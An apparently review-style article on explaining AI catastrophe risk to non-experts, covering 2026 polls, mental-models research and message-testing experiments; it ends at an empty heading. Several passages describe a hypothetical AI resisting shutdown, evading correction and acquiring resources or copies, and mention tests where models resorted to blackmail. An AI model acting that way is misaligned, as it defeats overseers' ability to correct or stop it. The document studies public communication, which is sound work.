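# Communicating AI Catastrophe Risk to Non-Experts: Methods and Evidence

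## What communicating AI catastrophe involves

Communicating AI catastrophe risk means explaining to people who do not work on artificial intelligence that advanced systems might cause a catastrophe, and why some people who build and study them think so. An AI catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. The public already hears conflicting claims about this risk. By September 2026, the chief executives of the leading AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI had joined Elon Musk in calling for slower development, while President Trump dismissed talk of existential risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

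Existential risk, the most severe kind of catastrophic risk, is the risk of human extinction or of an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but it would not be existential if civilization recovered. A listener may accept that AI could help kill many people and still find extinction absurd, so a speaker needs to know which claim is under discussion.

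AI could cause a catastrophe in two main ways, through misuse or loss of control. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI's help, for example if a small group with no training in virology relies on an AI system to make and release a dangerous pathogen. Loss of control is harm from a system that its operators can no longer correct or switch off. It usually starts with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. For example, a company might tell an AI system to keep its network running at all times, and the system might treat the engineers' attempt to shut the system down as an outage to prevent. This would be a nuisance on an office network, but if a far more capable system were in charge of power grids or weapons, people might never get control back. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of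 Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

Few people keep these categories separate. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. He or she then mentioned *Terminator*, the film about murderous robots, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." The job worry is about a present harm, meaning damage AI is already doing or is widely thought to be doing, such as job loss, bias, misinformation and harm to children. The film supplies a mental model, a working picture of how something operates and how it could go wrong. The last remark shows a lack of efficacy, which is the belief that a proposed response would work (response efficacy)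 and that one can help bring it about (self-efficacy, or collective efficacy when a group acts together).

### Aims and outcomes

A communicator may want to inform, to persuade or to mobilize. Informing succeeds when listeners end up with an accurate picture, whatever they then conclude. Persuading succeeds when they move toward the speaker's conclusion. Mobilizing means getting people who already agree to give time, money or a vote. A communicator can achieve one of these aims without the others. For example, a careful lecture may inform listeners even if it leaves some of them less alarmed than a film would.

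Informing succeeds when listeners understand the risk, which researchers can check by asking them to explain how the harm would come about. Persuasion aims first to change belief, meaning how likely people think the harm is. People in the field often express this as a P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. The figure is hard to interpret unless the outcome, condition and time span are specified. The same person may give very different figures for "extinction this century if nobody regulates AI" and "some kind of disaster by 2035". Persuasion aims next at worry, a feeling that can be strong even when the probability is low, as with fear of flying.

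Salience is how highly people rank an issue's importance relative to other issues, which is different from whether they say they are concerned when asked. Support for particular policies comes next, followed by action, such as calling a legislator or changing a vote. Policy support may be enough for a persuader, but a mobilizer needs salience and action.

Persuading people that AI could cause human extinction does not necessarily make AI a political priority for them. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran in May and June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, while 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents held the belief without listing the issue, so about 2% did both, or roughly one in thirteen of those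 who thought extinction likely. If that ratio held for people newly persuaded, a campaign that raised the belief from 27% to 40% would raise the share who list AI as a top issue by about one percentage point.

People also don't move through these outcomes in a fixed order. Policy support in the United States is much higher than salience. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Agreeing with a proposal over the telephone is easy, and respondents may not have thought it through. Jerusalem Demsas, editor of The Argument, made that point about a universal basic income, which voters support as a remedy if AI causes widespread problems. Some may have $15,000 a year in mind and others $50,000.

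### How researchers test a message

The strongest evidence on the effects of messages comes from survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different messages, or none, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, researchers can attribute to the message any difference between groups that is larger than chance alone would readily produce. They learn less about how long the effect lasts, since most respondents answer within minutes, or whether it would occur outside the survey, where people skim messages and opponents reply to them.

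In a before-and-after survey without a control group, the same people answer the same questions before and after they receive a message. The method is appealing because anyone who runs a workshop can use it. But participants can often guess what the organizer hopes to hear, the first questionnaire may itself make them think about the subject, and a news story may break between the two surveys. Without a comparison group that didn't receive the message, nobody can separate those influences from the message's effect.

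In a MaxDiff test, respondents see small sets of messages, perhaps four at a time, and pick the most and least compelling in each. The simplest score takes the number of times respondents picked a message as most compelling, subtracts the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and then divides the result by the number of times it appeared. This separates messages well because respondents cannot call everything "very convincing". But the score is only relative, so the top message may still change nobody's mind. People are also not always good judges of what would persuade them.

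Dial tests come from focus groups. Participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so the organizers can see which phrases they disliked. This helps with editing a speech, but the dial measures liking in the moment, usually in a small group that does not represent the public. A listener can dislike a sentence and still be persuaded by it.

An opinion poll with a good sample measures how concerned a population is, and repeating the question shows the trend. Polls cannot establish what caused either, so a rise in concern after a campaign is weak evidence that the campaign worked.

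To compare results across different scales, researchers often convert them to an effect size:

d = (average of the message group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. Suppose worry is scored from 0 to 100, the control group averages 50, the message group averages 55, and the standard deviation is 25. Then d is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the message is more worried than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Reliably detecting a difference this small takes several hundred respondents per group.

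### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Four national polls on AI appeared between mid-September and early October 2026. Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico. AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the survey organization NORC, polled 2,140 from a randomly recruited panel. Quinnipiac polled 1,202, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The fourth, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people and want to slow AI development but not stop it. The table compares figures from the first three polls with The Argument's from early summer. Words in quotation marks are the pollster's own, and the rest is paraphrase.

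| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac (Quinnipiac University Poll) | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Politico (The Express Tribune) | How great is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| The Argument (Jain) | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | Likely 27% |
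| Quinnipiac (Quinnipiac University Poll) | What should US AI companies do? (four options) | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
| Politico (The Express Tribune) | Pause AI development or continue it? | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| AP-NORC (Ortutay and Sanders) | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Real polls could support both an alarming headline, that 73% of Americans fear for human survival, and a calm one, that only 27% expect extinction, but the polls measured different outcomes. Quinnipiac asked about worry, and its phrase "could potentially" covers even unlikely outcomes. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That is a fair inference, but the figure doesn't show how large they think the risk is. Politico's respondents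 did rate its size, although "moderate" might mean 5% to one person and 50% to another.

Even the level of worry people report depends on how the question is asked. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that only half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI in August 2026. One would expect general worry about AI to be at least as common as concern about extinction alone, but people are probably more willing to say they are "somewhat concerned" about a danger a pollster has just described than to call themselves worried.

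The answer options matter as much as the question. Support for halting development was 30% when Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, and 48% when Politico set a pause against carrying on. It was just under two-thirds when the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, asked about an immediate pause until developers prove safety. Many people who would accept a pause seem to prefer a slowdown when one is offered, which fits the CBS result. Politico also gave a reason with each option, describing AI as already "good enough" in the case for a pause and citing its large benefits in the case for carrying on. The polls also differ in date and method, so only an experiment that randomly assigned the wordings could show how much of the gap is due to wording.

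A middle option has a similar effect on answers about general attitudes. Quinnipiac offered none when it asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34% chose good and 53% harm. Pew Research Center asked whether people felt more excited or more concerned, and let them say both equally. Roser reports that 9% were more excited, 52% were more concerned and 37% chose the middle option. Gallup (2026) also offers a middle answer, and its positive share was also 9%. Most people who would otherwise give the positive answer therefore seem to choose the middle one when it is available, while the negative share barely differs between Quinnipiac and Pew. The topic matters too. When Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked its good-or-harm question about education in March, 64% expected more harm, nine points above the figure for daily life in the same survey.

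Answers about the pace of AI are steadier. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) included a "not sure" option in February, which 16% chose, but 63% still answered "too quickly", almost exactly AP-NORC's share seven months later. The "not sure" option seems to have drawn people from the other answers, since only 19% told Pew the pace was about right. Results still vary between similar polls. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of all Americans thought the pace was too fast in early May. About three weeks later, a similar question found 71% among Democrats but less among Republicans and independents, so the overall share was lower. A shift of a few points between two polls is therefore poor evidence that opinion has moved. Larger shifts can be real. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this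 worry has risen since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives.

The margin of error that pollsters publish covers none of this, only chance variation in who is sampled. For a simple random sample of n people, it is at most about 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), which gives 2.2 percentage points for Public First's 2,064 respondents, the same margin it published. AP-NORC published 2.9 points for a slightly larger sample, presumably because its figure also allows for how it drew and weighted the panel. The way people are recruited can matter far more. Roser leaves out polls from opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and cites one such poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

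### Concern without salience

Salience questions ask people which issues matter most, and the results depend largely on how many issues they can choose. When AP-NORC asked in October 2026 which issues were among the most important for people's vote, 35% included AI, EconoTimes reports. The economy got 85%, the cost of living 84%, health care 69% and the Iran war 64%, so people could evidently name several. The Argument allowed two, and 6% chose AI, though that was in early summer, before the autumn's warnings. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) uses the strictest format, asking for the single "biggest issue facing the country today". On election day in November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), leaving about three in ten for all other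 issues combined.

An audience can therefore agree with nearly all of a warning about AI and still vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries. In September, about eight in ten respondents told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important job for the government. That was more than twice the share who counted AI among their main voting issues two weeks later.

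AI's low salience may not last. It ranked 29th of 39 issues in a pollsters' ranking that Gizmodo covered in spring 2026, but it had gained more importance than any other issue. People also seem to care more about AI when it affects the area where they live. EconoTimes reported that 72% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll opposed an AI data center in their own community, and that 30% in a Gallup survey called data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. Jain expects opinion to move quickly once a danger stops being theoretical, as he says it did with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022, after the Supreme Court had acted. In the same discussion, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to move opinion on AI.

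## Finding out what people already believe about dangerous AI

Polls measure how many people worry about AI but reveal little about what they imagine going wrong. Of two people who call themselves "very concerned," one may be imagining a robot uprising and the other a fraudster using a cloned voice, so the same explanation won't work for both. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, which followed up a poll with AI-assisted interviews of 500 US adults, argues that polls about AI contradict one another because respondents take "AI" to mean different things.

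Experts are in a poor position to guess what non-experts believe about dangerous AI. People overestimate how well they understand one another, especially when their backgrounds differ, according to Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023).

### The mental models method

Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the mental models method in the 1990s for hazards such as radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. In *Our Mental Models Approach* (2001), they say a message should cover what people need to know and don't already know. They complain that communicators instead ask experts what the public should hear, then pass the draft around the office for approval. A communicator could apply the method's five steps to loss of control as follows.

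The first step is to draw the expert model as an influence diagram, a chart whose arrows show which factors affect which. For loss of control, the main chain might start with developers training a system that ends up with a goal they didn't intend. The system has the tools to act on that goal, and it evades correction because being switched off would stop it from achieving the goal. It then gains money, computing power or copies of itself until its operators can't stop it. Side arrows would show commercial pressure cutting testing short and dependence on the system making people slow to turn it off.

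The method assumes that the expert model is more accurate than the public's. That is reasonable for radon, but AI experts disagree about loss of control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people rule it out as impossible. Another said the most pressing risk was "evil corporations" using AI unethically, not "evil AI". The diagram therefore shows the argument that worried experts make, and a communicator shouldn't present it as settled knowledge.

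The second step is to interview lay people with open questions, such as "How could AI cause serious harm?" and "What would happen next?" The interviewer avoids mentioning goals or shutdown before the interviewee does, since that could plant the idea. A small but varied group is enough. *Creating Effective, Evidence-Based Video Communication of Public Health Science (COVCOM Study)*, a Norwegian study plan for pandemic videos, follows a recommendation to interview about 10 to 15 people.

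A small number of interviews can show which beliefs exist but not how common they are, so the third step is a survey. Researchers might ask a larger sample whether they agree that "AI can only do what its programmers told it to do". The fourth step is to write material that addresses the gaps in understanding that are both common and important to the argument. Most people can't explain how a neural network works, but they don't need to in order to follow a warning about loss of control. However, someone who believes that programmers write out everything an AI system does won't get past the first link in the argument.

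Finally, the communicator tests the draft by asking readers to explain it back and by comparing it with another message. Researchers often skip this step. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches in early 2014, found over 100 papers that applied the method but only 12 that tested the resulting message against a control. All 12 reported a benefit on at least one measure, most often knowledge. But only five randomized their participants, only four tested the message on its intended audience, and at least one of the method's inventors worked on each of the seven American studies. There is therefore fair evidence that the method helps inform people, but much less that it changes how worried they are or what policies they support.

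### How people think AI becomes dangerous

No published study seems to have taken loss of control through all five steps. The closest work is by the FrameWorks Institute, an American organization that researches how to communicate about social issues. It interviewed 25 members of the public in October 2020 (FrameWorks Institute, 2021). For the expert side, its strategic brief drew on 11 interviews with researchers and advocates, with a focus on policing, child welfare and health care. The expert model was therefore mostly about bias, though the public interviews also revealed beliefs about takeover.

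The most familiar of these beliefs is that a robot will wake up and turn on its makers, as in films. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (O'Shea, Conklin and colleagues, 2021) describes a common assumption that technology is competing with people and working toward a takeover. The 25 scholars interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) thought that films, the press and technology companies pushed the public toward extreme views of AI as a threat or a salvation, but the interviews recorded expert opinion and did not measure what the public believes.

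In this model, the danger comes from consciousness. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that participants who had said AI thinks for itself and might take over seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious. FrameWorks considers that a success because it wants people to focus on bias and regulation. But the experts' argument doesn't depend on consciousness. A system could try to prevent its own shutdown, just as it would a network outage, without having any feelings about it. Telling people that AI isn't conscious can therefore remove their fear without answering the argument. The evidence for this reassurance is mostly qualitative, from interviews and from six focus groups with 36 people in total, which FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) dates to August 2023.

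A very different belief is that AI is a tool that does only what it is told. When FrameWorks asked 250 people to define AI, some called it a sentient, autonomous entity, while others stressed that it needs human input, programming and design. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) asked 330 Americans to describe AI to a friend and sorted the answers into four groups: 132 people described a system that finds patterns and makes predictions, 81 a human-like companion, 76 a force that disrupts jobs and society, and 41 an assistant that saves time.

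People who see AI as a tool have little reason to expect it to resist them. They may also assume that someone can always unplug it, although these studies don't count that belief separately. Everyday use probably does little to change this view. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 Americans and found that they widely recognized failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that begin with developers' choices about data, design and release. Loss of control would also begin during training, where users can't see it.

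People who see AI as human-like don't necessarily fear it. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and collected 11,790 metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024. Over that period, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer, and both qualities were associated with greater trust in AI. Many people who hear a warning about AI will therefore already think of it as a friend.

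Other people attribute the danger to the companies or criminals behind AI. FrameWorks found that people tend to blame harm on individual "bad actors" who use AI, and so underestimate the need to regulate the industry. In the study by Moreira and colleagues, 66 answers concerned irresponsible use, including crime, surveillance, and exploitation by companies and governments. Misuse is one of the two main routes to catastrophe, so people are right to worry about it. But those who think it is the only route may conclude that AI is safe if a responsible company controls it.

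What people mention also depends on whether they see a list. When Moreira and colleagues asked people for their fears and hopes in their own words, job loss came first and loss of control was not among the five main themes. The same participants then saw pairs drawn from 40 hopes and fears of prominent AI figures and chose which of the two they would wish money had been spent on. Keeping AI under human oversight came third, preventing it from destroying humanity sixth, and preventing its use to develop new pathogens 34th. Many experts consider biological misuse one of the more concrete dangers, but it may need more explanation than people's familiarity with disease would suggest.

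### Why people rejected a warning in 2023

In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, showed 1,101 Americans a public statement from that year that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It then sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one answer could fall under several.

The most common reason, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, usually without explaining why, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. 9% said AI would remain under human control, and 9% pointed to its benefits. About 5% thought AI could not do such harm, typically because it lacks feelings or sentience. 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction, and two people said AI has no physical body.

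The statement probably inflated the first figure, because it prompted respondents to compare AI with nuclear war and pandemics. Some respondents counted in that figure might still have backed measures to reduce the risk. Younger respondents raised other priorities more often than older ones (43% to 28%), but "older" meant above the median age of 30, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. The "not yet" answers are the most dated, because respondents were judging the chatbots of 2023.

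A belief can be common even if only a small percentage of people mention it in open-ended answers. Someone who thinks the whole idea is science fiction may write only "AI won't kill everyone". People may also come up with reasons after they have made up their minds, so answering their stated objection might not change their view. A survey that asks everyone about each belief would show how common each one is, but only an experiment could show whether answering an objection changes people's views.

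### Turning beliefs into a message

The table matches these beliefs with the steps of the loss-of-control argument. The studies above support the middle column to different degrees, and the evidence is least direct for the belief about unplugging.

| Step in the expert argument | Common lay belief | What a message must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Training can give a system a goal that its makers didn't intend | AI does only what someone programs or tells it to do | Developers train a system and then find out how it behaves; they don't write out each behavior |
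| The system can act on that goal without any feelings | AI would first have to become conscious or turn evil | A badly chosen goal and the ability to act on it are enough |
| A capable system may evade being switched off | Someone can always unplug it | It may appear to work normally until late, copies may run elsewhere, and people may depend on it |
| Operators can lose control without meaning any harm | The danger is the criminal or company using it | Even careful developers may be unable to check what a system will do |

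Few audiences need all four rows. A listener who fears that AI will "wake up" already accepts that people could lose control of it, and mainly needs to hear a more plausible cause. Someone who thinks of AI as a better calculator needs the first row before the others will make sense.

### Does human-like wording matter?

Anyone writing a message about AI risk must decide whether to say that an AI system "wants" or "decides" something. Critics argue that describing AI in human terms leads people to misjudge what it can do. *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, a toolkit the FrameWorks Institute published in August 2026, advises communicators to distinguish AI explicitly from human thinking.

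In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of anthropomorphic wording in an experiment at New York University and Boston University. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans without a computer science background and surveyed them before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. They analyzed responses from the 815 participants who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

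Four groups read neutral explainers, two about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and two about recommendation systems such as Netflix's. For each topic, one group read a version that described the system in human-like terms and the other read a plainer version. One human-like text said nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group, of 97 people, read the "Doomsday" packet, which contained three unedited excerpts covering catastrophic risks, warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

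Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is one

A factor of 7 means the data are seven times as probable if wording makes no difference as if it does. The factor for an effect is the reciprocal, in this case 1/7. The researchers treated factors between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. The table gives the three outcomes closest to catastrophic risk, all on five-point scales. The wording columns show the change among readers of the human-like version minus the change among readers of the plain version, calculated from the published averages.

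| Outcome | Wording effect, language models | Wording effect, recommendation systems | Bayes factor for no wording effect, both topics | Change after Doomsday packet | Bayes factor for that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that humans may lose control | +0.12 | −0.06 | 7.14 | −0.14 | 0.68 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.09 | +0.03 | 7.96 | −0.32 | 36.87 |
| View of AI's impact on society (higher is better) | 0.00 | +0.05 | 8.21 | −0.40 | 147,324 |

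With both topics combined, the data favored no wording effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on one. The evidence is weaker for loss of control, the outcome that matters most here. For language models alone, the Bayes factor for no effect on loss of control was 1.94, which is inconclusive. Bayes factors also depend on how large an effect the researchers expect, and Hou and colleagues allowed for effects of around half a point on these scales. When they halved that expectation, the factor fell to 1.09, so the data could hardly distinguish a small effect from none. A large immediate effect looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

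The Doomsday packet clearly changed some views. Hou and colleagues compared its readers only with their own earlier answers, which is weak evidence alone, but the other four groups provide a second comparison. Those groups became slightly more positive about AI's impact and about safety testing, and ended up about half a point apart from the Doomsday readers on each.

The loss-of-control result is harder to interpret because the statements changed between surveys. The first survey included mild statements, such as that people may rely too much on AI, while the second asked whether humans might become unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell in every group, probably for that reason. It fell least among Doomsday readers, by 0.14 points compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other groups, so the warning may have raised concern about control. The study also reports "strong evidence" that Doomsday readers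 used more human-like language in their writing afterward, but the Bayes factor of 2.67 is inconclusive by the study's own standard.

The experiment covered a single reading session, with paid online participants who were younger than the public and leaned Democratic. It didn't test human-like wording in a warning, so it can't show whether "the AI wants to survive" works better or worse than a plainer account of the same danger. People also have ideas about AI before they read a text, and changing a few verbs may do little to change those ideas.

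The results are compatible with those of FrameWorks, which changed the content of the message by stating explicitly that AI isn't conscious, while Hou and colleagues changed only the style. Communicators can therefore choose verbs mainly for accuracy and clarity, since replacing "thinks" with "processes" is unlikely to calm or alarm anyone much. "The system tries to avoid shutdown" is acceptable shorthand if the communicator also explains how training could produce that behavior and that it requires no feelings. Without that explanation, a listener who already pictures the film robot can easily take the sentence as confirmation.

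## Testing which arguments for catastrophic risk persuade

Replacing human-like verbs with plainer ones seems to change little, so the choice of argument may matter more. Few researchers have tested that choice directly. Most studies of AI warnings test a single message or compare warnings with good news, and the broadest comparison of arguments was small and informal.

### Ten arguments and a decoy about music

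In 2024, the research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans over four rounds, with 500 in the main round, and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one short argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a new estimate. Ten of the arguments were about AI risk. The eleventh, a control, was only a claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music, but AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity.

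In the main round, the first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. After a real argument, the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. 20% of people (about 100) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% did not change it. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least that wide would still occur roughly one time in fifteen. The round is therefore weak evidence that a short argument raises people's estimates at all.

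AI Impacts also published counterarguments alongside the arguments, but readers in the main round did not see the counterarguments. The table groups the arguments by how much they raised estimates.

| Effect on estimates | Argument | Reasoning | One listed counterargument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | Human non-alignment | AI may give some people far more power, which they may use in ways others find catastrophic | The same is true of anything that empowers people |
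| Largest | Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and puts them in more hands | Technologies that could cause extinction may not be feasible soon |
| Largest | Speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | AI may also help people take part faster |
| Middle | Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so a more able AI would dominate humans | Powerful countries don't usually wipe out weaker ones |
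| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable systems pursue goals that conflict with human welfare and gain the power to achieve them | Greater competence may not beat every other form of power |
| Middle | Inferiority | People hand most decisions to AI because it decides better, and so lose control | People already use far superior software without losing power |
| Smallest | Black boxes | Developers don't understand how their systems work, so bad surprises are likelier | The surprises need not be big enough to threaten humanity |
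| Smallest | Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that can leave everyone worse off | AI's effect on competition is unclear |
| Smallest | Large impacts | Very large changes tend to bring large risks | Electricity also has large impacts |
| Worst of all | Expert opinion | Typical experts often put the risk at somewhere between 0.4% and 5% | These experts have no record of forecasting so far ahead |

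The three most successful arguments involve familiar human problems getting out of control, while the next three present AI as a rival or a replacement. That fits the Quinnipiac finding that more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone. But only about 45 people read each argument. If 20% of them raised their estimates, that is nine people, so a few different answers could have changed the order.

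The expert-opinion argument lowered people's estimates, probably because it gave a figure of around 5% and many participants had started higher, as a reader commenting on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out. Someone who had just answered 24% would learn that experts considered the risk lower. The result is a reason not to quote a low number to a worried audience, but a text that cited worried experts without a number might have done better.

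People can rate an argument highly without raising their estimate of the risk. The argument about music ranked third from the top for being compelling but third from the bottom for raising estimates. One commenter noted that it is a good argument that AI will contribute to music, so people may have rated it on those terms. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

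How participants entered their answers also made a large difference. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and others pressed a button for a range. Slider users changed their answers more often, both up and down, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. People with buttons gave much lower first estimates, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look normal. P(doom) figures from two surveys may therefore not be comparable if people entered them in different ways.

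### What happens when the audience hears the other side

In AI Impacts' first round, each argument appeared with its counterarguments underneath, and 21 people lowered their risk estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur only about once in 80 tries. In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. People weren't randomly assigned to the two rounds, and the first had only 40 participants, but the difference gives reason for caution about testing a message in isolation, since a real audience will also hear from critics.

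Evidence from other policy areas is consistent with this. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), found that evidence of a policy's failure lowers support for it about as much as evidence of its success raises support.

The AI Impacts survey also presented the counterarguments last. One commenter suggested adding a reply after each one, which might cancel the reversal. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI risk. A public event at Harvard in March 2026 came somewhat closer, because the speaker could reply to counterarguments.

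*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put common objections to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

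The rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. The survey offered seven ranges, and the researchers replaced each with its midpoint, so the median jumped 20 points when the middle response moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people in the analysis chose the same range both times. The question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised estimates even before Soares spoke.

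Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up, a split that chance would very rarely produce. Other explanations remain possible, because there was no control group and Soares was testing his own talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to, though the survey was anonymous. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered only the first survey. If some of those 40 left because the talk put them off, the results leave out people it failed to persuade.

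The event moved newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard "a little" about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers may have had more to learn, or they may have been more willing to agree with the rest of the audience. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so the talk could have affected how much people thought they had known. Still, a hostile question doesn't seem to have undone the effect of the speaker's arguments the way unanswered counterarguments did in the AI Impacts survey.

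### Before-and-after tests of news coverage

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of extinction risks, tested the effect of ordinary news coverage. In its first study, from December 2022, it ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered questions before and after reading an article or watching a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

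The Observatory also asked people twice to list events that could cause extinction. It counted someone as more aware if they ranked AI higher the second time or mentioned it for the first time, and on average 40% of participants did so. It counted a fall in AI's ranking as "no effect", so random rises counted as successes and random falls did not offset them. Under the same rule, AI Impacts could have reported that arguments persuaded 20% of people and ignored the 15% who moved in the opposite direction.

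Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* repeated the exercise in April 2023 with seven media items and 350 Americans. Average estimates rose by 11 points after a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and by about 9 after items from CNBC and CNN. The smallest rises, around 4 points, followed a Fox News article and a second *Time* article. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better. But the items also differed in argument, author and length, and *Time* published both the most effective article and one of the least effective.

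Neither study had a control group, and public awareness was already rising on its own. Before seeing any material, 6.9% of participants listed AI as a possible cause of extinction in December 2022, and 12.3% did four months later. In a later survey, Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share had roughly doubled again. When a before-and-after study leaves weeks between its surveys, researchers could easily mistake a change like this for an effect of the message.

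Asking people whether a message changed their minds provides weaker evidence still. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson randomly assigned 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, to read one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79% said the text had made them more concerned. Everyone read a warning, so we don't know how many would have said the same after reading an unrelated text. A story about gradually losing control scored highest and an explanation of how AI systems take goals too literally scored lowest, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Wilson also reports a "medium" effect on concern, but the statistic used, Cohen's f, measures how much the four texts' scores differed from each other, not how much reading them changed people's concern.

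### Randomized experiments

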